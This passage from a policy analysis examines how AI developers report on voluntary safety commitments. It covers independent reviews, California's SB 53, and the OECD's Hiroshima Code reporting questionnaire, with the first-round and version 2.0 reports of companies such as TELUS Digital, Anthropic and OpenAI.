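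How much the public would gain depends on which version of the review a company chooses. In the cheapest, an accountancy firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The public would learn almost nothing from this, since a company could fail the review and still announce that it took place. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts review the company every year, and the company publishes a summary of their findings and delays certain activities until it complies in key areas.

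The main objection is that a reviewer who sees how a company protects its models could leak or misuse that information. Homewood and colleagues mention an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. They suggest limiting what each reviewer can see and logging which files they open, as other sensitive industries do. That seems a reasonable answer for documents and interviews, but less so for access to model weights.

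A more basic limit is that the reviewer checks a company against its own framework. If the framework says the company "may consider" a pause, the company passes whether or not it considered one. Reviews would therefore help most where commitments are already firm. When Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. Anthropic's covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

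The idea has since gained political support. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact that focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pact is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, which all six had already signed.

### California makes the promise binding

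Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has turned much of the Seoul promise into law for the largest developers. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, has nearly identical text and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

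On the fifth question, what happens when a company stays silent, SB 53 is far stronger than the Seoul commitments. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing or if it rewrites its framework without giving reasons. The law is also stricter than comply-or-explain on conduct, because explaining a departure from the framework does not excuse it. But the developer still chooses most of what the framework contains. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. The law also applies only to large frontier developers, so it may not cover the smaller signatories that have published nothing.

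Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If California's fines apply only to the compliance framework, Anthropic's broader promises remain voluntary, as they were at Seoul.

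## The Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD questionnaire

Organisations that report under the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct fill in a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. This comes close to addressing each commitment individually, which the White House and Seoul signatories never had to do.

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in May 2023 and adopted the Code later that year. The Code has 11 voluntary actions, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a policy group's guide, lists in short form. In brief, organisations that develop advanced AI should:

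1. identify and reduce risks;
2. watch for vulnerabilities after release;
3. report publicly on their systems;
4. share information about risks with others;
5. adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. invest in security;
7. help people recognise AI-generated content;
8. research safety;
9. build AI that helps with global challenges;
10. support technical standards;
11. safeguard the data that goes into their systems.

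Most of the actions in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct resemble the White House commitments and are about as broad. In March 2024 the G7's ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code, and the OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

### Thirty-nine questions

The first version of the OECD questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes. The questions range from how an organisation classifies risks to whether it supports the UN's development goals.

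The OECD questionnaire's questions are often more precise than the Code of Conduct actions they are based on, which helps with the first of the five questions. Almost any company could claim to invest in security, but it can answer yes or no to question 2g, on whether it has "an insider threat detection program". Google's January 2025 letter to the Brennan Center had left it unclear whether the company had one. Three months later, Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentioned "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse".

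Other questions are looser. Many begin with "how", and question 1e combines risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who report them. An organisation can answer one part at length and skip the rest without saying so.

The framework does better than the White House and Seoul commitments on the second question, because participants must answer all 39 items in the questionnaire. It does no better on the third. Several items include "If so, how?", but none includes "If not, why not?", so an organisation that answers no doesn't have to add anything.

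### What the OECD checks

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and to report again at least every 12 months. The OECD checks that each participant is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. It does not assess the accuracy or quality of the answers.

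Participants appear on an OECD web page with their names, logos and reports. The OECD may remove an organisation that:

- turns out to be based in an ineligible country;
- has not reported for over a year;
- ignores a request for a further submission;
- gave information it knew to be inaccurate, or acted in a way that is not in line with its report.

The last ground for removal goes further than anything in the White House or Seoul texts, because it attaches a consequence to poor follow-through. But it would be hard to use, because the OECD does not verify reports, so someone else would have to discover the problem, and the rules don't specify who decides. Removal would also do a company little harm, since the OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

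A company that never reports cannot lose its place on the OECD's list of published reports. At the end of November 2026, the list included no reports from Meta, Nvidia or xAI, all of which signed the Seoul commitments.

### "Not applicable" as an explanation

"Not applicable" can be a good explanation, but only if the company gives a reason that readers can check. A company that makes no images has no need to watermark them. If it said so in one sentence, outsiders wouldn't have to guess, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored Palantir.

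In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the Canadian technology services company TELUS Digital answered that questions about its privacy policies for AI, its sources of training data and its other transparency measures were each "not applicable to our deployment of AI Systems". The company gave no reason for these answers, because it did not identify what about its deployment made the questions irrelevant.

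On three other questions, TELUS Digital did give a reason, saying that it "does not deploy Advanced AI systems". Arcot and colleagues would probably have counted this as specific, since it is a claim about the company that can be checked. But the claim looks wrong, because TELUS Digital wrote in the same answer that its product Fuel iX is clearly labelled as an AI system. The OECD's definition of advanced AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions, so it seems to cover Fuel iX.

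The report also contains some clear departures from the code. TELUS Digital answered "Not at the moment" when asked whether it prioritises AI projects that support the UN's development goals, and again when asked whether it works with community groups on such projects. It gave no reason either time, though few companies would volunteer such an admission.

The company's answer on data quality is closer to comply-or-explain. It acknowledged that it has no specific policy on promoting data quality and described what it does instead, but did not explain why it has none. Some of the description reads like guesswork about the company's own practices, such as the claim that safeguards "likely extend to maintaining data quality for AI systems".

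Asked whether it publishes reports on what its AI systems can and cannot do, TELUS Digital instead described its security practices. The OECD's check would not catch this because the company did not leave the answer blank.

### Links in place of answers

Frontier developers have more to report, but some put little of it in their reports. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers only direct readers to other pages, mostly on the company's Transparency Hub. The table classifies five of the report's answers.

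| Subject of the question | Anthropic's answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training on risk policies (4b) | Yes, with security and privacy training at hire and every year, and an introduction to its safety framework | Direct answer |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (5a) | Reminders at sign-up and in conversations, and disclaimers in its terms | Direct answer |
| Publishing test results and limitations (3a) | All the listed information is public | Direct answer, without detail |
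| Insider threat detection (2g) | See two sections of the Transparency Hub | Link in place of an answer |
| Watermarking or labelling AI content (5b) | See one section of the Transparency Hub | Link in place of an answer |

The report contains no stated departure, with or without a reason, though there may have been some. The title of one linked section, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", hints that the answer on that topic was yes. The report includes no similar hint about watermarking, so if the answer there was no, a reader would have to follow the link to find out.

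Anthropic can reasonably defend linking to its hub instead of copying everything into the form. The hub groups its practices by commitment, which Wang and colleagues praised, and a copy would be a second version to maintain. But Anthropic was still updating the linked page, *Voluntary commitments*, in 2026, so someone who follows a link from the 2025 report may read something different from what the company attested to in April 2025.

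OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gave much more information. For example, it reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tested GPT-4o before launch. When asked about data quality and bias, including in training data, OpenAI also gave a reason for its approach, which the question had not requested. It said it does most of its effective testing and mitigation after the first stage of training because filtering data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. This gave readers a reason they could dispute, as an explanation should.

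### What the first round produced

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists the 13 companies that had pledged to take part at the launch. All of them reported, though Amazon was six months late. The other organizations that reported included a preparatory school in South Korea.

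The OECD's own analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), examined 20 reports. According to an OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarking and similar tools were still mainly pilots at larger firms. These findings rely on the organisations' own reports, which nobody had checked.

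Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of the reports more closely in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses. The survey is not representative because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, but their findings about the reports do not depend on the survey.

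The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, but length was a poor guide to content. Microsoft's was the longest, followed by TELUS Digital's at 43 pages, while Anthropic's had 10. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one report described a model and the other described company-wide practices.

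Two of the study's findings matter most for follow-through. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether they worked. Most also did not distinguish current practices from plans and pilots. Plans can be a good part of an explanation only if readers can tell them apart from what an organisation already does.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the most capacity to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies. They blame both the companies and the wording of the questions. A question such as "Does your organization do X?" invites a general assurance that it does.

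Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that joined the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report.

### Should anyone score the reports?

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They describe this work in the OECD post *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which has the same main title as the Brookings study. When they presented a draft scoring system at the meeting, several participants strongly objected because they feared that simple rankings would discourage organisations from taking part and turn reporting into a performance. The researchers came to think that organisations should get credit for being open when they publish a report, and that any evaluation should be qualitative and take context into account.

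Most of the people who objected to scores would have been scored themselves, but their objection had merit. A crude score would mark TELUS Digital down for its frank "Not at the moment" and might give Anthropic full marks for answering with a link. British investors' suspicion of departures from the corporate governance code already discourages that kind of frankness.

There is also a good case for leaving the questionnaire flexible, because loose definitions let companies working with small language models take part as well as frontier developers. Preparing the report made departments agree on terms and on who was responsible for what, which is useful even if no outsider reads it, and many of the Tokyo interviewees valued this preparation as much as the published report.

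The framework's reports are hard to compare, although comparability was one of its declared aims. As a result, companies with strong practices get little credit for them, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies with weak practices may prefer this. Readers could compare reports without anyone ranking them, but organisations would have to answer the same questions directly in the form and state whether they already do what they describe. Bogen and colleagues recommend these changes, and also that reports note which parts an independent auditor has reviewed.

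### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The questionnaire has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. It combines tick-boxes with free text, and marks each question as relevant to model developers, application developers or deployers.

This makes it easier to see who does what, and some of the new wording leaves room for an explanation. Question 1A asks how an organisation sets thresholds for severe risks, and mentions the Seoul commitments as one approach. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe what it uses instead. In the security section, a company can tick a box to show that it has contracted the work out to its model or infrastructure provider, which is a real reason for a small firm not to do it in-house. Organisations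 can also note whether their ways of telling users about AI are still planned or in testing.

But the answer to the third of the five questions is still no. About a dozen of the questionnaire's main questions offer "Yes", "No" and "Not applicable", and the follow-up questions come after a "Yes". An organisation that ticks "No" or "Not applicable" need not give a reason, so version 2.0 lets organisations give answers like TELUS Digital's least informative ones by ticking a box.

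The tick-box lists have a different problem because an empty box is ambiguous. On secure testing, organisations may complete the list "at the level of detail they consider appropriate", so a blank could mean that a company lacks the safeguard or chose not to mention it. A British company's silence on a provision is not ambiguous in this way. The form has arguably got worse on insider threats, where a list of measures with no box for "none" has replaced the direct question from version 1.

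The OECD received reports from 31 organisations between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Of these, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach, rather than just the model.

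Producing such counts from the first round would have required a lot of interpretation. The six organisations that reported no specific practice may have none, may consider their general risk process sufficient, or may have left a box empty.

### Who reported again

According to the OECD's list, 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by the end of November 2026. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google is almost certainly another, because the list has an unnamed American entry for 2026, and an entry from 18 April 2025, the date of Google's first report, is also unnamed.

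All four companies first reported in April 2025 and took more than a year to report again, so strictly speaking they missed the 12-month limit. They had a fair excuse, because the OECD was replacing the questionnaire until late May.

The other nine were ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. Their latest reports were all more than a year old, which is a ground for removal, but the reports were still on the list. There is no sign that the OECD has delisted anyone. It may have taken a company's logo off the participants' page and kept the old report available, but it has not announced any such removal. In its notice of the May launch, the OECD (2026) "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, which suggests that it treats the one-year limit as a request.

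That notice also listed 55 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. About 20 had done so by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had not. Mistral has also not published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. All three companies can still be included in the OECD's next analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027. If they miss that date too, they do not have to give a reason.
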